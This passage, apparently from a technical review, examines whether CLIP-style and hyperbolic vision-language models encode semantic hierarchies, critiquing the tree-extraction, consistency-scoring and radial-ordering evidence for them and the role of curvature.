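CLIP's actual objective, InfoNCE, converts similarities into probabilities and has no such simple solution. The researchers prove a similar result for it when λ is large. A strong penalty keeps the word vectors short, so all the probabilities are nearly equal and the objective behaves almost like the linear one. Large values of λ seem unnecessary in practice, since violations among the words in an artificial hierarchy fell from 1.76% to 0 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 0.001.

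The captions can produce most of this hierarchy, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a transfer from images to text. Suppose that photographs from the organism taxonomy's four leaf categories (bird, fish, flower and tree) have vectors at right angles between categories, so that birds look no more like fish than like flowers. Suppose also that a third of each category's photographs have its own name as their caption, a third have "animal" or "plant", and a third have "organism". With many photographs, the formula gives "animal" a cosine of 0.55 with "bird" and "fish", −0.58 with "flower" and "tree", and −0.99 with "plant". There are no violations, even though the photographs contain only flat groups.

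The words "bird" and "fish" are still no closer to each other than either is to "flower". If the captions followed a nonsense taxonomy that used one word for birds and flowers, that word would fit its members just as well. D is too large in this example for the theorem's guarantee to apply, but the formula for the word vectors still holds. The formula explains how a general word comes to resemble the words below it, but not why sibling words would resemble each other.

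### Tests with real photographs

The theorem guarantees nothing for real image embeddings. The subtracted term alone is too large to meet its conditions, and τ is above 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed the best word vectors under the linear objective and counted violations directly. They also randomly reassigned the general captions among the photographs, with each caption occurring as many times as before.

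| Fixed image embeddings | Image violations | Word violations | Word violations with reassigned captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 25.6% | 27.1% | 61.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.95% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.4% | 8.4% | 54.2% |

Much of the hierarchy survives, but for the two trained encoders the words have more than three times as many violations as the images. The subtracted term causes these extra violations because it ranges from 0.5 to 8.5 times the average photograph, depending on the word, and so moves some vectors much farther than others. The result is still far better than the theorem's worst case because all the shifts are along one line and partly cancel when we compare cosines.

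In a final experiment, the researchers trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch on ImageNet for 32 passes through the data. The text embeddings had the fewest violations, from the first pass onward, when captions named any level of the taxonomy. Violations fell less when captions used only the most specific names, and stayed high when the general captions were scrambled. This experiment is the most realistic support for the caption explanation, because neither encoder is fixed and the text vectors come from a real network.

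Scrambling the captions spreads "animal" over photographs of every kind, so it shows that consistent captions matter but not how much similarity between photographs adds. Training on consistent captions from an invented taxonomy would separate the two effects. If a word covering birds and hammers fitted its members as well as "animal" fits birds and fish, captions alone would be enough to produce the hierarchy. Any advantage for the real taxonomy would have to come from the photographs or from words that the names share.

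## Comparing trees extracted by clustering with human taxonomies

The violation percentage is the share of categories that don't fit a known taxonomy. Researchers can also build a tree from the embeddings alone and then compare it with a human taxonomy. They usually use agglomerative clustering, which returns a tree for any input, so getting a tree is not evidence of a hierarchy.

### Merging the closest groups

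Agglomerative clustering starts with each category in its own group and merges the two closest groups until only one is left. With average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between a member of one and a member of the other. Suppose five categories have these cosine distances (1 minus cosine similarity):

| | Dog | Deer | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
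| Dog | | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Deer | | | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Truck | | | | 0.4 |

Cat and dog are closest, so they merge first, at a height of 0.2. Deer's distance to the new group is the average of 0.5 and 0.4, or 0.45. Truck and ship are 0.4 apart, so they merge next, and deer then joins cat and dog at 0.45. The last merge joins the animals to the vehicles at 0.8, the average of the six distances between them.

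Hierarchical clustering always joins five categories in four merges, whatever the distances between them. If the vectors were random and high-dimensional, the closest pair would be a matter of chance, and all four merges would happen at nearly the same height. A diagram showing only the order of the merges would still look as orderly as the one for animals and vehicles.

Clustering also hides attributes that cut across each other. For example, horse, dolphin, truck and ship differ in kind (animal or vehicle) and in habitat (land or water). If both differences matter equally, the four vectors lie at the corners of a square, and horse is as close to truck as it is to dolphin. If a little noise then makes horse and dolphin the closest pair, clustering separates the animals from the vehicles, and habitat disappears from the tree. With slightly different noise, the groups would be land and water,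 and either tree would look sensible to a reader who saw only that one.

### How well a tree fits the distances

The cophenetic correlation measures how well a clustering tree preserves the original distances. It is the correlation, over all pairs of categories, between the original distance and the height at which the two categories join in the tree. It is 0.94 for the five categories in the table and 0.5 for the square.

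Embeddings can score high even without any groups. Three categories at distances of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 score 0.87, because three distances are easy to fit. Four vectors at right angles, with lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, score 0.95 by straight-line distance. Clustering joins the two shortest vectors first and then adds the others in order of length, so the tree reflects only each vector's distance from the origin. Cosine distance ignores length, but the same thing can happen if the vectors contain different amounts of a common direction. As with delta, a random baseline should match the embeddings' covariance, and here it also needs the same number of categories.

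Clustering doesn't necessarily find the tree that fits best. Gromov's tree construction never lengthens a distance, and for n points it shortens none by more than 2δ log₂(n − 2). But for 1,000 points with a relative delta of 0.2, typical of the image features that Khrulkov and colleagues measured, this limit is about twice the diameter and therefore useless. A low relative delta thus doesn't ensure that one tree fits the whole dataset.

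*Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity* (Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaZero, which searches for a tree with a smaller worst error. It adjusts the measured distances step by step, lowering delta while keeping the distances close to their original values. Worst-case delta is a maximum, which is hard to optimize with gradient methods, so DeltaZero uses a smooth approximation computed on random batches of 32 points. After each step, it repairs any distances that break the triangle inequality. At the end, it applies Gromov's construction to get an exact tree.

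DeltaZero had the smallest worst error (the largest error in the distance between any two points) on all seven datasets. Five were networks, and the other two used cosine distances between biological measurements, which makes them more like embeddings. For 3,005 mouse brain cells, DeltaZero's worst error was 0.24, compared with 0.43 for Gromov's construction alone. But the largest distance between any two cells was only 0.87, so DeltaZero's tree still got at least one distance wrong by more than a quarter of that. On the other biological dataset, its worst error was 0.70 and the largest distance was 0.99.

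A small worst error from DeltaZero on image or word embeddings would not be enough to show that the categories form groups. In the square, with sides of length 1, the clustering tree has a worst error of 0.21. A star that puts all four categories 1.21 apart has the same worst error and no groups at all. A useful test would compare the error of the best tree with that of the best star, both on the real embeddings and on random vectors with the same covariance.

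### Trees from thirteen vision-language models

In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) extracted trees from nine versions of CLIP and four similar models (ALIGN, FLAVA and two versions of SigLIP). The classes came from the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CUB (bird photographs). For each class they computed one vector from its training photographs, one from text descriptions and one that averaged the two. They then clustered the classes by cosine distance with average linkage, as in the example above.

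Each merge creates a parent, whose vector is the average of its two children's vectors, rescaled to length 1. To name the parents, the researchers embedded WordNet's nouns and adjectives using their synonyms and definitions, in phrases that began with "a photo of". They then gave each parent a different name, choosing the matches that minimized the total cosine distance between names and parents. Every group gets a name, even if its members have nothing in common. In the tree from SigLIP's image embeddings, for example, bird and deer form a group called "avifaunal", which means relating to the bird life of a region.

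The researchers tested the trees by using them to classify new photographs. Starting at the root, they compared a photograph's embedding with the vectors of the two children, moved to the closer one, and repeated this until they reached a class. If the classes form tight nested groups, this method should be nearly as accurate as comparing the photograph with every class directly. The table gives averages over the models and the three kinds of class vector, with the depth of a perfectly balanced binary tree for comparison.

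| Dataset | Classes | Depth of extracted tree | Depth of balanced tree | Direct accuracy | Accuracy through the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.3 | 4 | 87% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20.7 | 7 | 63% | 35% |
| CUB | 200 | 25.0 | 8 | 49% | 22% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 | 10 | 68% | 18% |

The extracted trees are very lopsided. On ImageNet, the deepest class is 51 steps from the root on average, while a balanced tree would need only ten. Clustering must often have joined a single class or a small group to a much larger group, as it does with the vectors of different lengths. This could mean the classes differ partly in their distance from a common centre, though a lopsided tree can also contain real groups.

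The depth of the tree also makes the classification test hard to interpret. If each choice were right 95% of the time, a photograph would get through 20 choices without an error only 36% of the time. The low accuracy on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence against a hierarchy, and the high accuracy on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for one, since its tree has few choices. Running the same test on trees of the same shape with the classes shuffled would show how much the grouping helps.

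Schwalbe and colleagues also let the classification stop at a parent when neither child was similar enough to the photograph. On the three larger datasets, this brought the answers closer to the last correct group in the extracted tree. It did not bring them significantly closer to the true class in SUMO, a human-made database of concepts.

Trees built from photographs classified much more accurately than trees built from text. On ImageNet, image trees reached 26% accuracy and text trees reached 3%, although direct accuracy was similar (69% for images and 63% for text). Image trees should have some advantage because new photographs resemble averages of other photographs more than they resemble text embeddings.

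### Scoring the trees against human ontologies

An ontology is a database of concepts and the relations between them. Schwalbe and colleagues compared their trees with the is-a links in three: SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. They replaced each group in a tree with the most specific ontology concept that includes all its classes, so a group of cats and dogs might become "carnivore". They then scored each link of the tree by the number of ontology links, k, on the path down from the parent's concept to the child's:

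link score = the smaller of 1 and 2/k, or 0 if there is no such path

The hierarchical consistency of a tree is the average score of its links. The 13 models' scores, averaged over datasets and kinds of class vector, ranged from 0.77 to 0.79 on Yago and from 0.86 to 0.89 on the other two taxonomies.

The formula behind these numbers can give high scores to wrong trees. Suppose a tree extracted for a taxonomy of organisms pairs bird with flower and fish with tree. The most specific concept that covers either pair is organism, which is also the concept for the root. In the taxonomy, each pair is therefore 0 links below the root, and each class is 2 links below its pair. If a path of length 0 counts as a path, every link in the extracted tree scores 1, and this wrong tree gets a perfect score.

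In a larger ontology, wrong trees would lose points at the links to individual classes. For example, if the classes are eight links below the root, a random tree has long jumps that score 0.25 at about half of its links, and most of its other links score 1. Its consistency would be roughly 0.6. Schwalbe and colleagues report no random baseline for this score, so we can't tell how much of the 0.77 to 0.89 comes from the models. (One of the paper's examples gives 0 to a link from "canine" to "equine", which seems to compare the groups' names instead of their members, so the code may differ from the formula.)

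This weakens the paper's main finding, that text encoders produce more plausible hierarchies than image encoders. The average advantage for text was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.032. That average excludes the bird dataset, where image trees scored higher against Yago than text trees did (0.87 versus 0.82).

The researchers also report a trade-off between accuracy and plausibility. Across their 156 experiments, direct accuracy correlated with consistency at −0.46 on SUMO, −0.30 on Yago and −0.22 on OpenCyc. But these figures pool four very different datasets. CUB has an average SUMO consistency of about 0.98 and an accuracy of 49%, while CIFAR-10 has about 0.81 and 87%. Such differences could produce the negative correlations even if more accurate models had equally plausible trees. The most accurate of the 13 models, the larger SigLIP, also had the highest average consistency on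 Yago and SUMO.

Edit distance has a clearer baseline. It is the fewest insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into another, and Schwalbe and colleagues divide it by the number of edits needed to delete the whole first tree and insert the second. Random binary trees score about 0.35 when they have very few leaves and about 0.5 when they have 100 or more. The image and text trees of the same model scored between 0.56 and 0.65, which suggests that they were no more alike than random trees. Their lopsided shapes may have raised the scores, though, because deep trees with different shapes need many edits even when their small groups agree. A fairer baseline would keep the shapes of both trees and shuffle the class names.

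In a final experiment, a small neural network learned to move the embeddings of CIFAR-10 photographs so that clustering would return a chosen tree. For FLAVA, this removed 87% of the difference between its tree and the text tree but lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%. The same procedure could make CLIP's tree match a tree with automobile and frog swapped. As with probes, a tree that appears after training such a network may come from the network rather than the original embeddings.

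### Disagreement with WordNet

A tree can disagree with a taxonomy because the embeddings are organized by something other than the taxonomy's criteria. Birds and deer are not close relatives, but people often photograph both outdoors among trees and grass. An image encoder that groups them may have learned this regularity in the photographs. To check that the grouping is not an accident of sampling, a researcher could cluster two separate halves of the photographs and see whether bird and deer are grouped in both. Schwalbe and colleagues mention background bias as a problem to remove in future work. They also report that their trees were fairly stable, with at most a nearest and a second-nearest sibling changing places.

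Some disagreement between the extracted trees and WordNet comes from the clustering itself. Clustering 1,000 ImageNet classes always produces 999 parents, but Nguyen and colleagues tested only 375 general categories above those classes. Most of the parents would have no counterpart among these categories, even if the embeddings matched WordNet perfectly.

WordNet's multiple parents can also cause disagreement. For example, dog is under both canine and domestic animal, and house cat is under both cat and domestic animal. Dog is therefore two links from both wolf and house cat, although the biological route from dog to house cat, through carnivore, is five links long. The shortest paths among dog, wolf, house cat and wildcat fail the four-point condition, because the sums are 4, 7 and 8 and the two largest are not equal.

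WordNet lists dog under both canine and domestic animal, so a researcher who keeps one parent per sense has to drop one of them. If the study drops domestic animal, an embedding that puts dogs near house cats looks wrong, even though WordNet supports that grouping. Schwalbe and colleagues avoid this by letting concepts in their ontologies have several parents. But a group of concepts may then have more than one most specific shared ancestor, and the choice between them can affect the score.

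### Trees against flat groups and attributes

Even a tree that fits well may not be the best description of an embedding. In the square example, two numbers, 1 for a difference in kind and 1 for a difference in habitat, reproduce all six squared distances exactly. The clustering tree has three adjustable heights and still fails to reproduce four of them. A flat division into plants and animals fits the four leaves of the organism taxonomy as well as a tree does, so comparing a tree with flat groups requires categories on at least three levels.

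Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, developed a general method for making such comparisons. They consider several forms that data might take, including separate clusters, chains, rings, trees and grids. For data D, they look for the form F and the particular structure S of that form with the highest probability:

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F)

The term P(D | S) is high when things close together in the structure have similar features. The term P(S | F) penalises needless complexity. For example, every chain is also a grid, but there are many more possible grids than chains, so any one chain has a lower probability as a grid than as a chain. If both forms fit the data equally well, the method chooses the chain. It chose a tree for animal species' features, a chain for US Supreme Court judges' votes and separate groups for friendships among prisoners.

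The method can only choose among the forms it is given. *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation* (2016) removes this restriction by searching for any graph with few links that explains the data. On artificial data made from a tree, clusters or a ring, its search recovered the correct graph in all ten runs. The wider search matters for embeddings because they may combine a tree with attributes such as habitat, and a fixed list of forms may not include that combination.

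Researchers don't seem to have run either method on trained embeddings, although it would be fairly easy. A simpler alternative would be to hide a tenth of the distances between categories, fit a star, flat groups, a tree and a set of attributes to the rest, and see which best predicts the hidden distances. This would prevent a model from doing best just because it has more adjustable parameters. The months, which Karkada and colleagues found arranged in a circle, would be a good check, since any tree has to separate some neighbouring months at its top split.

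There is some direct evidence of an arrangement that cuts across categories. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared 18 expressions for water, such as "snow", "fog" and "boiling water", with temperatures in degrees Celsius. They derived a vector for each from the activations of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and computed the steps between vectors, such as the step from icy to boiling water and the step from 1 to 100 °C. They then asked whether water steps that resembled each other corresponded to temperature steps that resembled each other. The rank correlation was 0.62, against an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels. (The shuffled value is above 0 because two steps that share an endpoint are similar whatever the labels.)

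The water expressions are therefore arranged partly by temperature, even though the text used to derive their vectors contained no numerical temperatures. Matching steps in the two sets were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07, so a single "warmer" direction does not explain this arrangement. Cowley and colleagues did not fit a tree to the same vectors. A tree that separated ice, liquid and vapour would also follow temperature to some extent, so the hidden-distance test would be needed to determine whether the finer order within each group improves the predictions.

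## Distance from a centre as a measure of generality in vision-language models

Researchers can look for the levels of a tree in embeddings without building the tree. They choose a central point, called the root, and measure how far each caption's embedding lies from it. The claim is that general captions such as "animal" lie nearer the root than specific ones such as "a goat eating leaves". CLIP isn't trained to produce this order, so finding it there would be more surprising than in models that are. Earlier work had mostly shown examples. *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2024) was the first systematic test on CLIP and similar models.

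### The empty caption as a root

The origin can't serve as the root for CLIP, because CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1 and all captions are then equally far from the origin. Alper and Averbuch-Elor use the embedding of an empty caption instead, since an empty caption could accompany almost any image. If the caption e and the root r both have length 1,

‖e − r‖² = 2 − 2 cos(e, r)

so a caption's distance from the root depends only on its cosine with the empty caption. In CLIP, the "radial" order is really about direction.

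We would expect this order from Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of CLIP's text embeddings, which puts "animal" near the average of many kinds of animal photograph. But a category whose members don't belong together would also be closer to the root than its members are. Suppose bird, fish, flower and tree have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and the root is their average, rescaled to length 1. Bird is then 1 away from the root. The average of bird and fish, rescaled in the same way, is only 0.77 away, and so is the average of bird and flower. Distance from the root can therefore show how wide a range of things a caption covers, but not whether those things belong together.

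Alper and Averbuch-Elor use the exterior angle to judge whether a specific caption, such as "cat", belongs under a general one, such as "animal". They extend the line from the root to "animal" and measure the angle at "animal" between this extension and the line to "cat". The angle is 0 if "cat" lies on the extension.

### Testing the order on HierarCaps

Alper and Averbuch-Elor built a dataset, HierarCaps, that gives each image four captions, each of which implies the ones before it:

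animal → goat → goat on island → a goat eating leaves of a lemon tree on the island

The last caption in each set comes from an existing dataset. The researchers had the language model Llama 2 write the shorter ones for about 900 captions, and used a second model to discard sets in which the specific captions didn't imply the general ones. Llama 2 then invented more sets in the same format. The researchers trained a small model on about 10,000 of these and used it to produce 73,000 sets for training and 1,000 for testing. They found that 75% of the automatically produced test sets were fully valid, and then corrected the test sets by hand. Usually only the step from the first caption to the second is an is-a relation, and the later steps add details of the scene.

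For each image, they ranked the four captions by distance from the root and compared this ranking with the true order using Kendall's τ. The four captions form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and swapping two neighbouring captions lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.67.

They also moved outwards from the root in steps, retrieved the caption that best matched the image at each distance, and counted how many of the image's four captions they had retrieved. Finally, they compared exterior angles between single words with HyperLex, a set of human ratings of the degree to which one word is a kind of another.

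| Model | Order of captions (τ) | Share of captions found | Correlation with HyperLex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| CLIP, base size, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| OpenCLIP, huge size | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| OpenCLIP, huge size, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| MERU, large size | 0.79 | 0.11 | not reported |
| CLIP's base design, trained from scratch on HierarCaps | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

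MERU is a hyperbolic model built to represent hierarchy, but CLIP does better without having been trained for the task. This is not a very fair test of MERU's geometry, because MERU is a weaker model in general. In an ordinary image search, it ranks the right image in its top five 32% of the time, compared with 60% for CLIP's large version. This general weakness is probably also why MERU finds a low share of the captions.

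The fine-tuning changes only the text encoder, in one pass through the training captions. It makes the exterior angle from "animal" to "goat" smaller relative to the angle from "animal" to an unrelated caption such as "portrait". A second loss term keeps the embeddings close to their original directions, and ordinary image search hardly changes. The order improves even without this loss. Training on the same captions with CLIP's usual objective raised τ from 0.89 to 0.95, and adjusting only the root's position raised it to 0.93. On HyperLex, the fine-tuned model scores 0.51, still below the 0.69 of LEAR, a set of word vectors trained on examples of the is-a relation.

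### Caption length and word frequency

The captions in HierarCaps are also largely ordered by length. The automatic procedure kept a third caption only if it was at least two words and ten characters shorter than the fourth. In 72% of the test sets, however, the first two captions have the same number of words.

We can estimate how well word count alone would do by assuming that the third caption is always longer than the first two. In the 72% of sets where the first two tie, ranking by word count orders five of the six pairs correctly and the sixth at random, for an average τ of 0.83. In the other sets, τ is 1 or 0.67, depending on which of the first two captions is longer. The overall score would be between 0.79 and 0.88. The original CLIP's 0.89 is barely above this range, and the scores of OpenCLIP and MERU are inside it.

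Another reason for caution is that the encoder trained from scratch scored 0.93 on order, higher than the original CLIP, although it could not match captions to images and had learned little about which concepts are subtypes of others. A model can evidently put these captions in order even if it has learned little about what they mean.

Alper and Averbuch-Elor checked whether caption length affected the results for fine-tuned CLIP. They repeated the test on the 72% of caption sets whose first and second captions are equally long, and on the 34% whose last two captions differ in length by at most four words. Every score changed by less than 0.015. The first check is good evidence that the fine-tuned model puts "animal" nearer the root than "goat" for some reason other than word count. The second is weak because the last caption is still usually longer.

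But fine-tuning had taught the model this order with 73,000 examples. For the original CLIP, a τ of 0.89 guarantees only that the model orders the first two captions correctly about two-thirds of the time. If all its mistakes were in the sets with equal word counts, it would be right in 54% of those sets.

Controlling for length doesn't rule out an effect of word frequency. General words are often common, and they might lie near the empty caption because of their frequency, not their generality, just as frequent tokens lie near the origin in some language models. Pairs such as "mammal" and "dog" would help separate the two effects, because "mammal" is more general but probably rarer.

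### The exponential map and entailment cones

MERU and a later model, HyCoCLIP, don't rescale embeddings to length 1, so they can use length to represent generality. Their encoders work in ordinary flat space. Only the last step, the exponential map, places each output vector v in a hyperbolic space with curvature −c. The map keeps the vector's direction and stretches it:

x = v × sinh(√c ‖v‖) / (√c ‖v‖)

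Here x contains the point's spatial coordinates. The amount of stretching depends only on the product √c ‖v‖. The vector becomes 1.015 times as long when this product is 0.3, 1.18 times at 1, 3.34 times at 3, and about 1,100 times at 10. Hyperbolic space is therefore almost flat near the origin, and the curvature matters only for embeddings well away from it.

Both models use a contrastive loss, which brings matching images and captions close together in hyperbolic distance. They add a loss based on entailment cones to put general items before specific ones. Each general item x has a cone that opens away from the origin, with half-angle

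ω(x) = arcsin( min{1, 2K / (√c ‖x‖)} )

where K is a constant, 0.1 in these models. The specific item y should lie inside the cone, and the loss for the pair is

max(0, exterior angle from x to y − η ω(x))

where η is a constant near 1 that adjusts the width. Cones are wider near the origin, so an item that has to cover many others should move inwards.

*How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (Byrman, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the pairs each model is trained on. MERU treats a caption as more general than its image, since many images could fit the same caption. HyCoCLIP also uses image regions and the phrases that describe them, treating a region as more general than the whole image and a phrase as more general than the full caption. In each pair, the more general item is the one with less detail. Neither model is given a taxonomy that places "dog" under "animal".

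The half-angle reaches its maximum of 90 degrees when √c ‖x‖ is 0.2 or less. The edge of the cone is then at the right angle used in hierarchical orthogonality, where the step from the general item to the specific one is perpendicular to the general item. Everything beyond that edge counts as more specific.

### How flat the trained models are

In 2026, two groups independently asked how much of the hyperbolic geometry these models use. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) measured √c ‖x‖ in seven released versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP, a related model that divides its embedding among many small hyperbolic spaces. The largest value for any image was 0.37, at which the exponential map stretches a vector by 2.2%; a 10% stretch would need 0.84. In the base-size MERU and HyCoCLIP, the hyperbolic distance between two embeddings typically differed from the straight-line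 distance by 0.1% to 0.2%.

The models learn c during training, but it can't fall below 0.1, and it ends at that limit. To test whether this limit made the models worse, Kim and colleagues trained new ones on 13.1 million image–caption pairs, some with the usual limit and some with a limit of 0.001. The table gives the results for images, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Lower limit on c | Final c | Average length | √c × length |
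|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU, base size | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.94 | 0.297 |
| MERU, base size | 0.001 | 0.029 | 1.05 | 0.178 |
| HyCoCLIP, base size | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.64 | 0.202 |
| HyCoCLIP, base size | 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.02 | 0.195 |

With the lower limit, HyCoCLIP's curvature c fell to less than a tenth of its previous value while its vectors became three times as long, so the geometry hardly changed. A value of c is therefore uninformative without the vector lengths. The reduced curvature did no obvious harm to retrieval, as HyCoCLIP's image and caption retrieval improved by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points and MERU's scores moved by less than half a point.

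Byrman and colleagues trained MERU, HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and ARGENT in two sizes on about 3 million image–caption pairs, then scored each trained model with and without the exponential map. (ARGENT replaces the cones with a direct penalty on the exterior angle.) Removing the map changed average accuracy over 16 classification datasets by at most 0.09 percentage points and average retrieval by at most 0.23, with no consistent direction. They got the same result with the released versions of MERU and HyCoCLIP, which were trained on much more data. This is about what we should expect, since the map preserves directions and changes lengths by only a few percent.

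### Flat models with the same hierarchy losses

The map could still have helped during training. In the runs by Byrman and colleagues, c started at 1 and took up to a tenth of the training to reach 0.1. Curvature might have put the embeddings in a good arrangement during those early steps, and the models might then have kept it.

To test this, the researchers trained a Euclidean counterpart for each of the eight models. They kept the same data, schedule and loss weights, but calculated every distance, exterior angle and cone in flat space. The Euclidean model had the higher classification average in six of the eight pairs and the higher retrieval average in seven. On five measures of how far incorrect predictions were from the correct class in WordNet, the Euclidean models did better in 30 of the 40 comparisons, worse in nine and the same in one.

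These counts do not show that flat space is better. Byrman and colleagues trained each model only once, the scores were close, and the five WordNet measures overlap heavily. They also set the width of the flat cones to the width that the hyperbolic models reach at the end of training, so the Euclidean models benefited from a setting taken from the hyperbolic runs. Still, if curvature were responsible for much of the performance, removing it should have lowered the scores.

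After the early training steps, the two models in each pair also placed captions, images and regions at nearly the same average distances from the origin. The losses can therefore produce these levels without curvature. Similarly, in Bansal and Benton's WordNet experiments, the apparent advantage of hyperbolic space in high dimensions disappeared when the comparison with the Euclidean model was made fair.

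### Why the curvature falls

This is partly because a model can satisfy the cone loss by lowering its curvature, c. For a caption whose vector has length 0.6, lowering c from 1 to 0.1 widens the cone's half-angle from 19 to 90 degrees without moving the vector. Many images that were outside the cone are then inside it, so the loss falls even though the model hasn't learned which captions are more general.

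Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each loss pushed on c in six training runs. While c was falling, the cone loss pushed it down at every step. Its push was typically 10 to 140 times as strong as the contrastive loss's, even after accounting for the cone loss's smaller weight in training.

They then trained MERU and HyCoCLIP without the cone loss. The curvature still fell to its limit, but took about 10,000 steps instead of 7,400. √c times the average length of the image vectors briefly rose to 1.6 or 1.7, large enough for curvature to matter, then shrank. It fell to about 0.1 in the two runs they continued to 40,000 steps. The cone loss therefore speeds up the collapse but isn't its only cause. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that can shorten the embeddings, may also contribute.

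When HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP were trained with the cone loss and the lower limit on c, their region images ended within 0.013 of 0.2, the point where cones reach their full width. The cone loss may stop pushing there because the cones can't get any wider. Researchers could test this by changing K, which would move that point, and checking whether the embeddings move with it.

### What the ordering loss achieves

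By the end of training, the captions' cones are as wide as they can be. In the HyCoCLIP models that Kim and colleagues trained with the usual limit on c, at most 0.4% of images lay outside their captions' cones, and in MERU about 3% to 5% did. They call a low rate "near-trivial" for such wide cones. This is slightly too harsh, because in nearly flat space an image inside a 90-degree cone must lie farther from the origin than its caption and in a similar direction. But a model can meet the distance condition by placing images in general farther out than captions, which does not show whether "animal" is nearer the centre than "dog".

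The evidence of order between phrases and captions is better. Kim and colleagues paired each of 935 full captions with a phrase describing a region of the same image. In the hyperbolic models, the caption had the longer vector more often than in shuffled pairs, by 4.7 to 6.4 standard deviations. Differences in text length did not explain the result. The order was strongly reversed for CLIP's vectors before rescaling. So the hyperbolic models tend to place more detailed descriptions farther from the centre. MERU does this even though it never trained on regions.

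This order doesn't reliably extend to is-a relations. One test paired each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 with the broader class that contains it. If length measured generality perfectly, the narrower class would have the longer vector in every pair. In the three released base-size models, this was true of only 35% to 61% of pairs. No released hyperbolic model scored detectably higher on the real pairs than on shuffled ones, and in the largest difference, about 5 percentage points, the shuffled pairs scored higher.

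This test would detect an excess of 13.5 percentage points over the shuffled score 80% of the time, but could easily miss a smaller one. Some of CIFAR-100's broader classes also have long names, such as "household electrical devices", which could work against the expected order. A test that adjusted for name length and made comparisons within each broader class found a small difference between general and specific concepts in MERU, but none in HyCoCLIP or PHyCLIP.

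Kim and colleagues also tried to use the order to move through WordNet. They started from a specific category, moved towards the origin and retrieved the nearest category at each point. When the candidates were limited to the category's own branch, all four models in the main test showed some tendency to go from specific to general, but none reached the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a usable order. When the candidates came from the whole hierarchy, only one of the four passed even a lower threshold.

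### Better directions, with or without curvature

Some hyperbolic models match WordNet better than CLIP. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 classes, the correlation between cosine distance and WordNet distance was 0.37 for a base-size CLIP, 0.49 for MERU and 0.47 for HyCoCLIP. Cosine distance ignores vector length, so this advantage is in the directions of the vectors. Adding the difference in vector length to the prediction explained at most 0.3% more of the variation. This is weaker evidence against a radial order than it seems, because the classes are all about equally general and even a perfect radial order would give them similar lengths.

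HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP have a clearer advantage for broad categories. When Kim and colleagues searched for images in categories from the top five levels of WordNet, these two models had an average precision of about 0.33, compared with 0.18 or 0.19 for CLIP and MERU. Curvature can't explain the difference, since MERU is hyperbolic too.

In *Hyper3-CLIP*, Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues (2026) compile a similar comparison for ImageNet. On average, the predicted class was 3.60 WordNet links from the correct one for CLIP, 3.63 for MERU and 3.17 for HyCoCLIP. Correct predictions count as 0 links, so some of HyCoCLIP's advantage may come from being right more often.

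HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP both train on image regions, but the extra data alone don't seem to improve accuracy. In *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision–Language Models* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), CLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 32.7% without the regions and their phrases and 32.5% with them, while HyCoCLIP reached 36.4%. The way HyCoCLIP's losses use the regions must therefore matter, and Byrman and colleagues' version of HyCoCLIP shows that those losses work just as well in Euclidean space.

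### Separating direction from distance

Luo and colleagues accept the case for hyperbolic space but argue that the usual training works against itself. Let ρ be a point's distance from the origin multiplied by √c, δ the distance between points p and q multiplied by √c, and θ the angle between them as seen from the origin. Then

cosh δ = cosh(ρ_q − ρ_p) + sinh ρ_p sinh ρ_q (1 − cos θ)

The first term grows with the difference in the two points' distances from the origin. The contrastive loss, which brings "dog" and a photograph of a dog together, therefore penalises the difference that the ordering loss requires. It does so even if the two points lie in exactly the same direction from the origin.

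The conflict doesn't depend on curvature. In flat space, with r for distance from the origin,

‖p − q‖² = (r_q − r_p)² + 2 r_p r_q (1 − cos θ)

and the first term again penalises a difference in level.

Luo and colleagues' own model, AURORA, separates the two goals. It matches images to captions by cosine alone, leaving distance from the origin free to represent generality. An item q counts as more specific than p if

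ρ_q − ρ_p ≥ θ / β

where β is a constant. A specific item that points in a different direction from the general one must therefore lie farther out. Unlike the usual cone, this region doesn't widen just because the general item moves towards the origin. AURORA also trains on mismatched pairs, so a caption that accepts unrelated images incurs a loss.

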